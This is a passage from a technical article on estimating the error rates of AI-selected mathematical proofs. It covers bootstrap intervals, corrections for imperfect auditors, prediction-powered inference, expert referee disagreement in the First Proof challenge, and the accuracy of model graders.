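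Statisticians account for this loss by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of outputs per problem and r is the correlation between the verdicts on two outputs for the same problem. With four outputs per problem and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so the 200 outputs give only as much information as 80 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 21% to 41%. The effect can be even larger when the audit finds no errors. If 50 outputs come from ten problems, and the outputs for each problem are always all correct or all wrong, finding no errors is equivalent to finding 0 errors in 10 independent outputs, and the true error rate could be as high as 26%.

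Analysts usually handle this with a cluster bootstrap, which does not require an estimate of r. They draw problems at random with replacement, keep all the graded outputs for each problem drawn, and recalculate the error rate. They repeat this thousands of times and use the range that covers the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With this method, Fang and colleagues estimated a false discovery rate, which they call the "false-acceptance rate", of 8.7%, with an interval of 6.3% to 11.5%.

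### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

The simple estimate treats the auditor's verdicts as the truth, but auditors overlook some errors and reject some good work. An auditor's sensitivity, s, is the chance of rejecting a wrong output. Specificity, t, is the chance of passing a right one. (Papers on model judges often swap the two names, because they treat a right answer as the thing to detect.)

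If a share π of the selected outputs is wrong, the auditor's rejections come from two sources. Wrong outputs that the auditor catches make up πs of the sample. Right outputs that the auditor rejects by mistake make up (1 − π)(1 − t). The rejection rate q is the sum of the two:

q = πs + (1 − π)(1 − t).

Collecting the terms with π gives q = (1 − t) + π(s + t − 1), and solving for π gives

π = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

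Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose an auditor with a sensitivity (s) of 80% and a specificity (t) of 95% rejects 30% of a sample. The corrected error rate is 0.25/0.75, or 33%, which is higher than the raw rejection rate because the auditor accepted more wrong outputs than it rejected right ones. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true error rate π equals (1 − t)/(2 − s − t), which is 20% for this auditor. The raw rate therefore makes systems with a true error rate below 20% look worse than they are and systems above 20% look better.

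To measure s and t, the people running the audit slip in reference items, which are outputs whose quality they already know. They then count how many of the wrong ones the auditor rejects and how many of the right ones it passes. These counts have sampling error too. With n graded outputs, a wrong reference items and b right ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + π²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − π)²t(1 − t)/b] / (s + t − 1)².

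The table applies this formula to four auditors who each reject 60 of 200 outputs, with 50 wrong and 50 right reference items.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | s + t − 1 | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 0.93 | 30% | 22% to 38% |
| 80% | 95% | 0.75 | 33% | 22% to 45% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.50 | 40% | 21% to 59% |
| 40% | 80% | 0.20 | 50% | 0% to 100% |

The quantity s + t − 1 is 1 for a perfect auditor and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The correction divides by this quantity, so when it is small, a small error in the rejection rate becomes a large error in the corrected rate. For the auditor in the last row, a rejection rate of 33% instead of 30% would raise the corrected rate from 50% to 65%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking and reporting s + t − 1 before relying on any corrected figure.

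The formula can also give impossible results. An auditor with a specificity of 65% would reject 35% of outputs even if all were right, so if it rejects only 30%, the corrected error rate is negative. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, but a clearly negative estimate suggests that the assumed specificity is wrong for these outputs.

The correction fails when the auditor rejects nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model judge that reported no errors in a batch of work by transaction agents. Without independent human grades, the paper points out, a reported rate of 0% places no limit on the true rate, because a judge that never catches anything would report the same figure. If the auditor's sensitivity is known, the true rate can be bounded, but only loosely. For example, if an auditor who catches one wrong output in five rejects none of 50, the true rate could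 still be as high as 29%.

The reference items must resemble the audited outputs. Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions. The judge's s + t − 1 was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, one corrected comparison ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence. Selected outputs carry a similar risk, because the wrong ones among them have passed one checker and may be harder to catch than ordinary errors.

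A bootstrap can account for both clustering and uncertainty about the auditor's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On a test set, GPT-5.4 had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 82 papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity to reflect those small counts, and reapplied the correction for GPT-5.4's errors.

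### Letting a model grade everything

Experts may have time to grade only a few hundred outputs, while a model can grade all of them. In prediction-powered inference, a model grades every selected output and experts grade a random sample of them. The method then uses the difference between the model's and the experts' grades on that sample to correct the model's overall result. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

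Suppose the model passes 90% of 2,000 selected outputs, and experts grade a random sample of 200. In that sample, the model passes 88% and the experts pass 70%, so the model's pass rate is 18 points too high. The corrected pass rate for all 2,000 is therefore 90 − 18 = 72%, and the false discovery rate is 28%.

This calculation does not use the model's sensitivity or specificity. It works even if the model's mistakes follow a pattern, because the part the experts graded contains the same pattern. The result depends on how that part was drawn. Most applications assume a sampling plan that does not change as grades come in, and audits that choose the next output based on earlier grades need special versions of the method.

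The Rogan–Gladen correction can use the same data, with the 200 outputs graded by both the experts and the model in place of the reference items. If the model rejected 22 of the 60 outputs that the experts rejected, and 2 of the 140 that they passed, its sensitivity is 37% and its specificity is 99%, so s + t − 1 is 0.35. Since the model rejected 10% of all outputs, the corrected false discovery rate is about 24%.

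Both methods in effect start from the experts' 30% error rate and adjust it for an unlucky sample. The model rejected 12% of the outputs the experts checked but only 10% of all outputs, so the experts' sample was probably a little worse than average. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this 2-point difference directly. The Rogan–Gladen correction first divides it by 0.35, and so subtracts 5.7 points, because a model that catches so few errors would show only a fraction of any real difference in quality. But some of the 2 points may be due to chance in which errors the model caught, and dividing by 0.35 magnifies the effect of chance too.

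| Method | Points subtracted from 30% | False discovery rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' 200 grades alone | 0 | 30.0% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.0 | 28.0% | ±5.7 points |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 1.4 | 28.6% | ±5.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 5.7 | 24.3% | ±10.7 points |

PPI++, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference, adjusts how much of the difference to subtract to minimize the variance. If the model's grades are uninformative, it subtracts almost nothing, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the experts' grades. The plain version always subtracts the full difference, so with a poor enough model it is less precise than the experts' grades alone.

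Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge model is perfect. They also compared the methods on real votes about which of two chatbots gave the better response, using human labels for a tenth of the votes. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

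Adding model grades to expert grades can improve precision only slightly. In the example, the model's 2,000 grades improve precision about as much as 57 more expert grades would. A million model grades would barely improve on that, because the margin cannot fall below 5.5 points unless the experts grade more outputs.

The Rogan–Gladen correction improves on expert grades alone only if the model is accurate. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that, even with unlimited model grades, a model with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 87% on both when 30% of outputs are wrong, and about 93% when 10% are wrong. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of an answering model with a judging model on multiple-choice questions. The correction would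 have needed fewer human labels than direct grading in only 6 of those pairings, even under ideal conditions.

The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage when the expert grades come from a different set of outputs. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate if the share of wrong outputs changes, provided that the auditor's sensitivity and specificity do not. Prediction-powered inference becomes inaccurate under the same change. In the earlier search, for example, the false discovery rate rises from 16.1% at 4 draws to 42.5% at 64. The auditor with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity rejects about 1 percentage point too many outputs at 4 draws, but at 64 draws it rejects 36.9%, which is nearly 6 points too few. Prediction-powered inference using the gap measured at 4 draws would subtract another point and report 36%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would give 42.5%.

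### Grading rejected outputs as well

An audit that covers only accepted outputs, like Aletheia's, can't show how many right outputs the verifier rejected or pin down its false-acceptance rate.

Farahat's audit shows how misleading it can be to check only the items a model accepts. About 95% of the postings that the model marked as remote were remote according to their text, so an auditor who looked only at those would have approved the model. But Farahat also compared the labels with the employers' own records and found that the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs.

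To find correct outputs that the verifier rejected, graders need a random sample of the rejected outputs, so the system has to store them. The accepted and rejected samples usually cover different shares of their groups, so each graded output has to count for the number of outputs it represents. If a verifier accepts 1,000 of 10,000 candidates and graders read 200 from each group, each graded output counts for 5 outputs in the accepted group and 45 in the rejected group.

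| Verifier's verdict | Candidates | Graded | Each stands for | Right in the sample | Estimated right | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 140 | 700 | 300 |
| Rejected | 9,000 | 200 | 45 | 10 | 450 | 8,550 |

The verifier accepted about 700 of 1,150 correct candidates, or 61%, and about 300 of 8,850 wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 3.4%. Without the weights, the same grades would give acceptance rates of 93% for correct candidates and 24% for wrong ones.

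The estimated number of correct candidates is imprecise because each one found in the rejected sample represents 45 in the full rejected set. Finding 10 in a sample of 200 is consistent with about 250 to 800 correct candidates in that set. The verifier may therefore have accepted anywhere from 46% to 74% of all correct candidates.

Graders can also divide the rejected outputs into groups and sample some groups more heavily, as long as they record each output's chance of selection. Fang and colleagues divided solutions into four groups by how many of the eight reviews had found no error, then graded 150 from each group.

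| Reviews that found no error | Verifier's verdict | Share of all solutions | Right according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Accepted | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 | Rejected | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 | Rejected | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 | Rejected | 31.8% | 2.8% |

Fang and colleagues estimate that 18.1% of the rejected solutions were right, weighting each of the three rejected groups by its size. A simple average over the groups would give 31%, which is too high because it gives too much weight to the small group of solutions with a single objection.

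About half of the wrongly rejected solutions had only one objection. If the verifier accepted solutions with seven clean reviews out of eight, it would recover them, but the false discovery rate would rise from 8.7% to about 12%.

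## When expert graders disagree

The correction for an imperfect auditor assumes that each output is either right or wrong, and that whenever graders disagree, one of them has made a mistake. Many disagreements do arise this way, and a second opinion can expose the mistake. But sometimes two competent graders notice the same gap in a proof and differ on whether it matters. Settling that kind of disagreement requires an agreed rule for how large a gap a correct proof may have.

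### Why experts reach different verdicts

Graders can easily overlook errors in model-written proofs. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a known result in a stronger form than the real one, or leave the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that systems in First Proof, the challenge with unpublished research problems in which ProofCouncil took part, often wrote out routine steps in detail and hurried past the hardest ones. One solution used a theorem that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere, and the main difficulty of the problem lay in that distinction. All three referees recommended rejection, but the editors remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

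First Proof's first batch of problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading. OpenAI consulted experts and announced that six of its proofs were probably correct. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Harvard FAS reports that some solutions from that batch were nearly impossible to check.

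A grader from the wrong field is more likely to miss an error. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded model-written proofs, could decline to grade a proof if they lacked the expertise or found the argument too convoluted. First Proof asked each problem's author to suggest referees. Even so, one referee wrote that only a limited number of experts could understand a solution about von Neumann algebras, a specialised area of analysis.

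Graders also disagree about when a gap in a proof is a serious error. Nie and colleagues use two written policies that give opposite verdicts on the same gap. Olympiad graders expect a complete argument, and the policy for olympiad solutions treats a missing argument as a substantial error if the result depends on it and a competent reader could not readily supply it. Research mathematicians often accept a sketch from a colleague, and the policy for research problems treats the same gap as minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason why the route fails.

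Finally, graders can read the task differently. One First Proof problem asked for which probabilities p an inequality about weighted coin flips holds. The mathematicians who posed it had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and considered a full answer very hard. ProofCouncil's solution ruled out most values above 1/3 and proved the inequality for two families of smaller values. All three referees asked only for minor revisions, so the partial answer passed. ProofCouncil also made real progress on a geometry problem that asked for a proof of a specific statement, but it didn't finish the proof, and the referees rejected the solution. A grader who thought the coin-flip question required an answer for every value of p would have rejected both solutions.

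In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) list low agreement between reviewers and missed major errors among the well-known faults of journal reviewing.

### First Proof's 39 submissions

For the second batch, in June 2026, the First Proof organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. A technical failure lost one solution, leaving 39. The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and assigned two or three to each submission depending on how intricate it looked. The referees did not know which system had written which solution. They met in person for two days and could ask each other mathematical questions, but each had to judge independently. An editorial board then read the reports and issued a single verdict on each submission.

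| Verdict | Meaning | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The organisers counted the 17 submissions in the top two categories as passes. The other 22, or 56%, failed. The failure rate would have been 87% if only flawless proofs had passed, and 49% if proofs needing major revisions had also passed.

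Some referees asked the editors where the boundaries lay. The editors told them that a submission with errors or gaps needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to repair it without anyone checking the repair, and major revisions otherwise. They also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. This rule decided several cases. One solution adapted a published paper, partly line by line, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected it immediately, but it passed because the mathematics was right.

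The editors' summaries describe two clear disagreements among referees. On a problem in computability theory, one referee called ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions because some statements were hard to follow, and the editors chose minor revisions. On a problem about matroids, referees debated whether another ProofCouncil solution needed major revisions or should be rejected. The solution attributed a key fact to the literature, but the fact was not there. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, then agreed that proving it would take substantial work. The editors rejected the solution.

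Neither split affected whether the submission passed. In a third case, all three referees asked for major revisions, though one placed the solution between major revisions and rejection. The summaries describe no case in which one referee passed a solution that another failed. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than if the referees had worked alone, because they had discussed the mathematics with each other.

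The referees graded each system's final submission, whether or not a verifier had accepted it, so the 56% failure rate is not a false discovery rate. One of the four systems was a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with no separate checker. At least five of the failed solutions also included a statement that they were incomplete, and a working verifier would have withheld those.

First Proof changed its grading for the third batch, in October 2026, when about 30 referees assessed five systems on ten new problems. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so they could penalize missing citations without lowering the grade for the mathematics (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). The separation mattered for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which answered seven of the ten problems correctly but gave adequate citations in only four of its solutions (First Proof, 2026).

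First Proof published the average of the referees' scores for each solution. Averaging can fail a proof that a majority vote would pass. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1 and a proof needs an average of 0.5 to pass. If two referees consider a proof correct and give it 1, but a third gives it −1, the average is 0.33 and the proof fails. Three referees with moderate doubts could produce the same average, so an audit that uses averages should also publish the individual scores.

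The third batch also introduced negative scores, which First Proof describes as an incentive for systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Anthropic's system submitted nothing on some problems. Withholding doubtful answers lowers the share of submitted answers that are wrong, even if the system solves no more problems, so results from the two batches should not be pooled.

### A benchmark without the disputed proofs

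In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) turned the second batch into a test for automatic proof checkers. On the organisers' advice, they first discarded all solutions from one system whose proofs each contained many errors. Of the rest, they kept only solutions that every referee had rated essentially flawless or every referee had rated as needing major revisions. This left 16 of the 39 solutions, 3 correct and 13 flawed. The flawed group must include outright rejections, because the editors gave only three verdicts of major revisions.

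These counts match the editors' verdicts exactly if the discarded system was Momus, from Princeton, which failed on nine of the ten problems. The other three systems had 29 submissions, of which 13 failed and 16 passed. The selection kept all 13 failures but only 3 of the 16 passes, which raised the share of flawed submissions from 45% to 81%.

The referees agreed on most of the lost passes. Eleven had a verdict of "minor revisions", and the referees agreed on at least six of those. The editors judged the other two "essentially flawless", so at least one referee must have graded each of them lower. These two mild splits are in addition to those the editors' summaries describe.

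For testing a proof checker, clear-cut labels are more useful than a representative sample. But three correct proofs are too few to estimate reliably how often a checker rejects good work. The list of errors also depends on the referees. Barkallah and colleagues had GPT-5.5 merge the referee reports into 24 distinct errors, so a checker that finds a real error no referee mentioned is penalized for a false alarm. On this test, one run of their method found 66% of the listed errors, compared with 54% for an ordinary model judge.

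Dropping split verdicts from an audit can make the measured error rate too high or too low. Suppose two experts grade 200 outputs, both pass 130, both reject 40, and they split on 30. Without the splits, the error rate is 40 out of 170, or 24%. The true rate could be anywhere from 20%, if every split output is right, to 35%, if every one is wrong. Dropping the splits gives the true rate only if errors are as common among them as among the other outputs.

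Dropping items that experts disagree on also makes graders look better than they are if experts disagree mostly on subtle errors. Suppose an auditor catches 90% of the errors in undisputed reference items but only 75% of errors in general, and passes 95% of correct outputs. If 30% of the selected outputs are wrong, the auditor rejects 26%. Using the inflated 90% in the correction formula then gives an estimated error rate of 25% instead of 30%.

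### What a second or third grader can fix

Suppose an expert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% grades 1,000 selected outputs. If 100 are wrong, the expert rejects 80 of them and 90 of the 900 right ones, so the false discovery rate appears to be 17% when it is actually 10%. More than half of the rejected outputs are right. If 500 are wrong, the expert rejects 400 of them and 50 of the 500 right ones, so the rate appears to be 45% when it is actually 50%. Two systems with these true rates would appear to differ by 28 percentage points instead of 40.

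The table shows what happens if several such experts grade the same outputs and err independently.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reading when 10% are wrong | Reading when 50% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 80% | 90% | 17.0% | 45.0% |
| Reject if either of two graders rejects | 96% | 81% | 26.7% | 57.5% |
| Reject only if both graders reject | 64% | 99% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Third grader decides the splits | 90% | 97% | 11.5% | 46.2% |
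| Drop the splits | n/a | n/a | 9.1% | 43.3% |

Using two graders without a good rule for handling disagreements can be worse than using one. Having a third grader settle the disagreements works best overall, and only 19% to 25% of the outputs need a third reading. Dropping the outputs that graders disagree on does surprisingly well when errors are rare, but only because every error in the example is equally hard to spot.

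Extra graders cannot find errors that every expert misses, and adding them can make the estimated error rate less accurate. Suppose all experts miss the same 20% of wrong outputs and catch the rest, and each independently rejects 10% of right outputs. If the true error rate is 50%, one grader would estimate it at 45%. Two graders, with a third to settle disagreements, would estimate it at about 41%, because they wrongly reject fewer right outputs, and those rejections had partly offset the missed errors.

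Auditors can't work out how accurate graders are from how often they agree. In the example with 10% wrong outputs, two independent experts both reject 7.3% of outputs and split on 19.4%. Two independent experts with a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 93.5% would produce the same figures on a set where 20% of outputs are wrong. Auditors who see only the two sets of verdicts therefore can't tell whether the error rate is 10% or 20%. They need reference items, or a third grade on every output together with good reason to think the graders err independently.

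A vote also ignores the reasons behind the verdicts. On the coin-flip problem, one solution relied on a false lemma, and the reviews gave an explicit counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample, so a single referee who finds one should outweigh any number who noticed nothing. An adjudicator should therefore see the alleged error and decide whether it is real, which is easier than reading the whole proof and probably more reliable.

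Adjudication works less well when graders agree on the facts but not on the grade, because an adjudicator without a written threshold would only add another opinion. In the matroid case, everyone knew which step was missing and roughly how hard it would be to supply. The gap might count as minor under Nie and colleagues' policy for research problems, because nobody had shown that the claim was false.

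An "uncertain" label lets graders record doubt instead of guessing. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* could use one for borderline cases, and found it especially useful for nearly correct proofs with subtle errors. They applied it to under 3% of proofs. An audit can report two accuracy rates, one counting uncertain cases as right and the other counting them as wrong. For this corpus, the two rates would differ by less than 3 percentage points.

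But the label records only the doubts graders have. An expert who overlooks an error in a long calculation will usually pass the proof with confidence. The human figure on the corpus's grading test is 90.4%, so human graders must have erred or disagreed on many proofs that nobody flagged.

### Dividing by the pass rate of good work

Auditors can also adjust for strict graders by dividing the pass rate of the audited outputs by the pass rate of items known to be good, as METR did with its 68% baseline.

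This adjustment assumes that graders never pass a wrong output. Let π be the true share of wrong outputs, s the sensitivity and t the specificity. Graders pass a share (1 − π)t + π(1 − s) of the outputs. Dividing by t and subtracting the result from 1 gives an adjusted error rate of

π(s + t − 1)/t.

This equals π only if s is 1. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the adjusted rate is always 78% of the true rate, so a true rate of 10% becomes 7.8% and one of 50% becomes 39%. In the second case, the unadjusted rate of 45% is closer to the truth. The division corrects for wrongful rejections but not for missed errors. The full correction formula corrects for both, but it requires known-bad items as well as known-good ones.

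Graders must also be as strict with the good items as with the correct outputs they audit. They may be more lenient with a human proof in a familiar style than with an equally correct model proof full of odd notation. The division would then count their dislike of the model's style as model error. Older reference items can cause the opposite problem if standards have risen, because graders will reject items that were once acceptable, making the adjustment too generous.

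The items assumed to be good may also contain errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites Epoch AI's review of its own benchmark FrontierMath, a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems. Human reviewers found errors in 42% of them, and Epoch AI revised 135 and removed 12. Suppose 10% of an audit's "good" items are wrong, and 10% of the audited outputs are too. Graders will pass 83% of both groups, so dividing one pass rate by the other will give an estimate of zero errors. First Proof had an expert referee each human solution before the second batch began, and the authors revised some as a result. Reference proofs for an audit need at least that much checking.

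### Re-reading only the disagreements

Auditors short of time may re-examine only the outputs on which the verifier and the expert differ. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis. In the 1990s they used it to evaluate new genetic tests for chlamydia against the older method of growing the bacteria in culture. When a sample was positive on the new test but negative in culture, they ran a further test and often reclassified the sample as infected. Alula Hadgu criticised the practice in "The discrepancy in discrepant analysis" (*The Lancet*, 1996). Because nobody retested the samples on which the two methods agreed, the new test's apparent accuracy could rise but not fall.

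The same bias affects an audit of selected outputs. The verifier has accepted all of them, so it disagrees with the expert only on the ones the expert rejects. A second reviewer who reads only these can overturn rejections but will never see an error that the first expert missed. In the earlier example, with 500 wrong outputs among 1,000, the first expert rejects 400 of the wrong outputs and 50 of the right ones. A perfect second reviewer would reinstate the 50 and report an error rate of 40%, which is further from the true 50% than the first expert's 45%. A second reviewer who decided by coin toss would lower the reported rate to about 22%, making the verifier look much better.

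The remedy is to also re-read a random sample of the outputs on which the graders agreed, and to weight the results by the size of each group. The first expert passed 550 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A careful second reading of 100 outputs drawn at random from the 550 would find about 18 errors, enough to show that the first expert had missed many.

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, used a stronger model to re-examine disagreements between model and human graders. Three inexpensive models graded 1,000 olympiad proofs that human experts had already scored from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. When all three models had to pass a proof for it to be accepted, their combined verdict differed from the human one on 121 proofs. They accepted 45 that the human grader had failed and rejected 76 that the human had passed. GPT-5.5,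 the stronger model, graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier score. It agreed with the combined verdict on 10 of the 25 accepted proofs and 8 of the 15 rejected ones.

GPT-5.5's verdicts do not establish that 40% of the false positives were human mistakes. The judges accepted about 310 proofs, and the human failed 45 of them, for a false discovery rate of 14.5%. Removing 40% of those 45 would lower the rate to 8.7%. But GPT-5.5 did not re-grade any of the roughly 265 proofs that both the judges and the human had passed. If it would have failed more than 7% of those, the false discovery rate based on its verdicts would be above 14.5%. The 40% is also imprecise because it comes from only 25 proofs, and the true share could be anywhere from about 21% to 61%.

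Grayzel does not treat the stronger model's verdicts as the truth, and notes that a human's label isn't doubtful just because one more model disagrees with it. Part of the disagreement came from the scoring scale. Human graders had given 32 of the 45 false positives a 4 or a 5, but the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. A judge that rated a proof as mostly right but incomplete had to give it a 1 or a 6, and a 6 was a pass.

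GPT-5.5 had to use the same four scores. When it agreed with the human that a proof was a false positive, it gave the proof 0 or 1, on average 2.9 points away from the human's score, so they agreed that the proof failed but not on how good it was. Its verdicts typically depended on a single technical judgement, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it, a question on which a stronger grader has no special authority.

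## How accurate stronger model graders are as auditors

The best model graders agree with human experts on about nine in ten pass-or-fail verdicts on competition proofs. University-level proofs are harder for them. In a test published in February 2026, the strongest judge passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed. A grader's sensitivity (the share of wrong outputs it fails) and specificity (the share of right outputs it passes) matter more to an audit than its overall agreement rate.

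### What makes a grader stronger than the verifier

Some improvements give the grader information that the verifier lacked. A reference solution gives it a complete argument to compare against, a rubric lists which flaws count, and tools can check whether a program runs or a cited theorem exists. A more capable model brings more mathematical knowledge. Extra reasoning time lets the model work through steps it would otherwise skim, though it adds no outside facts. Grayzel found that the extra time helped GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a great deal but made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

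Asking the same model to grade a proof several times mostly repeats its judgement. Suppose a model detects a certain error in 60% of independent readings. A majority vote over five readings detects it 68% of the time. If the model detects an error in only 10% of readings, the majority vote detects it less than 1% of the time, which is worse than a single reading. Rejecting a proof if any of the five readings flags an error would catch that error 41% of the time. But if each reading also wrongly flags 5% of sound proofs, this rule rejects 23% of them.

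*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* reported in September 2026 that about 1% of incorrect proofs passed when all 16 judgements of a proof had to be favourable, but 17% passed when 14 were enough. So about one in six incorrect proofs drew only one or two objections in 16 judgements, although the test set favoured difficult cases. The source of the extra judgements also mattered. Eight judgements from one version of the model let through eight incorrect proofs. Adding eight from a version with further training removed six of those, while adding eight from another version removed only two.

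Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found only a small gain from voting over repeated scores. They inserted errors into correct solutions of six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 solutions that deserved different scores from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Two human experts reached 0.76. In the October 2026 results, the models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Taking the most common of 16 scores raised kappa by about 5% over a single score, partly because the researchers used settings that made the repeated scores nearly identical.

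Another way of using 16 rounds worked better. The model first argued for each of the eight possible scores, then rated how fair the arguments were, returning more often to the promising ones. Compared with the best majority vote, kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Considering the case for a low score may lead a model to find flaws it misses in ordinary readings.

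### Pass-or-fail verdicts on competition proofs

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They saw each proof without the model's name, along with a reference solution where one existed, and marked it correct or incorrect with a written reason. After several hundred proofs, the researchers also gave them a list of possible gaps in each proof, compiled by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. The judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts about as often after this change as before, so the researchers concluded that the lists had not biased them.

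Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. This agreement rate is the corpus's human baseline, but both judges can make mistakes. If each errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so 90.4% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 5% per judge. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error.

The researchers then tested models on 292 of the proofs, counting the human labels as the truth.

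| Judge (2025 results) | One pass | Majority of five passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Only 36% of the proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, higher than GPT-4.1. Training on the corpus's human labels raised the one-pass accuracy of OPC-R1-8B, a small model, by 13 points, whereas four extra passes raised GPT-5's accuracy by only 1.5 points.

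If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would match them only about 95% of the time. If GPT-5's errors are unrelated to the human errors, its true accuracy is about 94% in one pass and 95% by majority vote, the same as a human judge's. The margin of error on 292 proofs is about 3.5 percentage points either way.

We can't tell from GPT-5's 89.3% accuracy alone how often it would miss flaws in an audit or how often it would wrongly reject sound outputs. Its sensitivity could be anywhere from 83%, if all its errors were missed flaws, to 100%, if all were wrongful rejections. Its specificity would be 100% in the first case and 70% in the second.

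Three of the four models compared were less accurate at judging their own proofs than those of any other model. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85% to 88% of the others'. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had the same weakness, but Qwen3-235B did not. A model is therefore a poor choice to audit its own output.

This weakness also affects a search in which one model both writes and selects the answers. On hard problems, 26% of o4-mini's proofs were correct. When o4-mini chose among eight of its own proofs, 36% of its choices were correct if it graded each proof separately and 47% if it compared them in pairs. Human judges therefore still found more than half of the selected proofs wrong, although some problems may have had no correct proof among the eight.

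The corpus also includes solutions to final-answer problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 reached the right answer about equally often. But when the human judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%. Not every model judge can detect this difference. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was weak at spotting flawed reasoning behind right answers.

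Reference solutions made little difference to the accuracy of these pass-or-fail verdicts, changing it by between −2.7 and +4.7 points across judges (−0.3 for GPT-5). They seem to matter more for partial credit. In Ospanov and colleagues' test, the highest kappa without a reference solution or marking scheme was 0.53. *RefGrader* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect solutions but awarded partial credit inconsistently, and that rubrics derived from reference solutions brought its scores closer to human ones.

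A reference can also make up for a weaker model. Every judge had a reference in Grayzel's August 2026 results, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts on 87.5% of 200 olympiad proofs, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences are within the margin of error. By contrast, Grayzel cites a study without references in which cheap judges trailed the leading models by about 10%.

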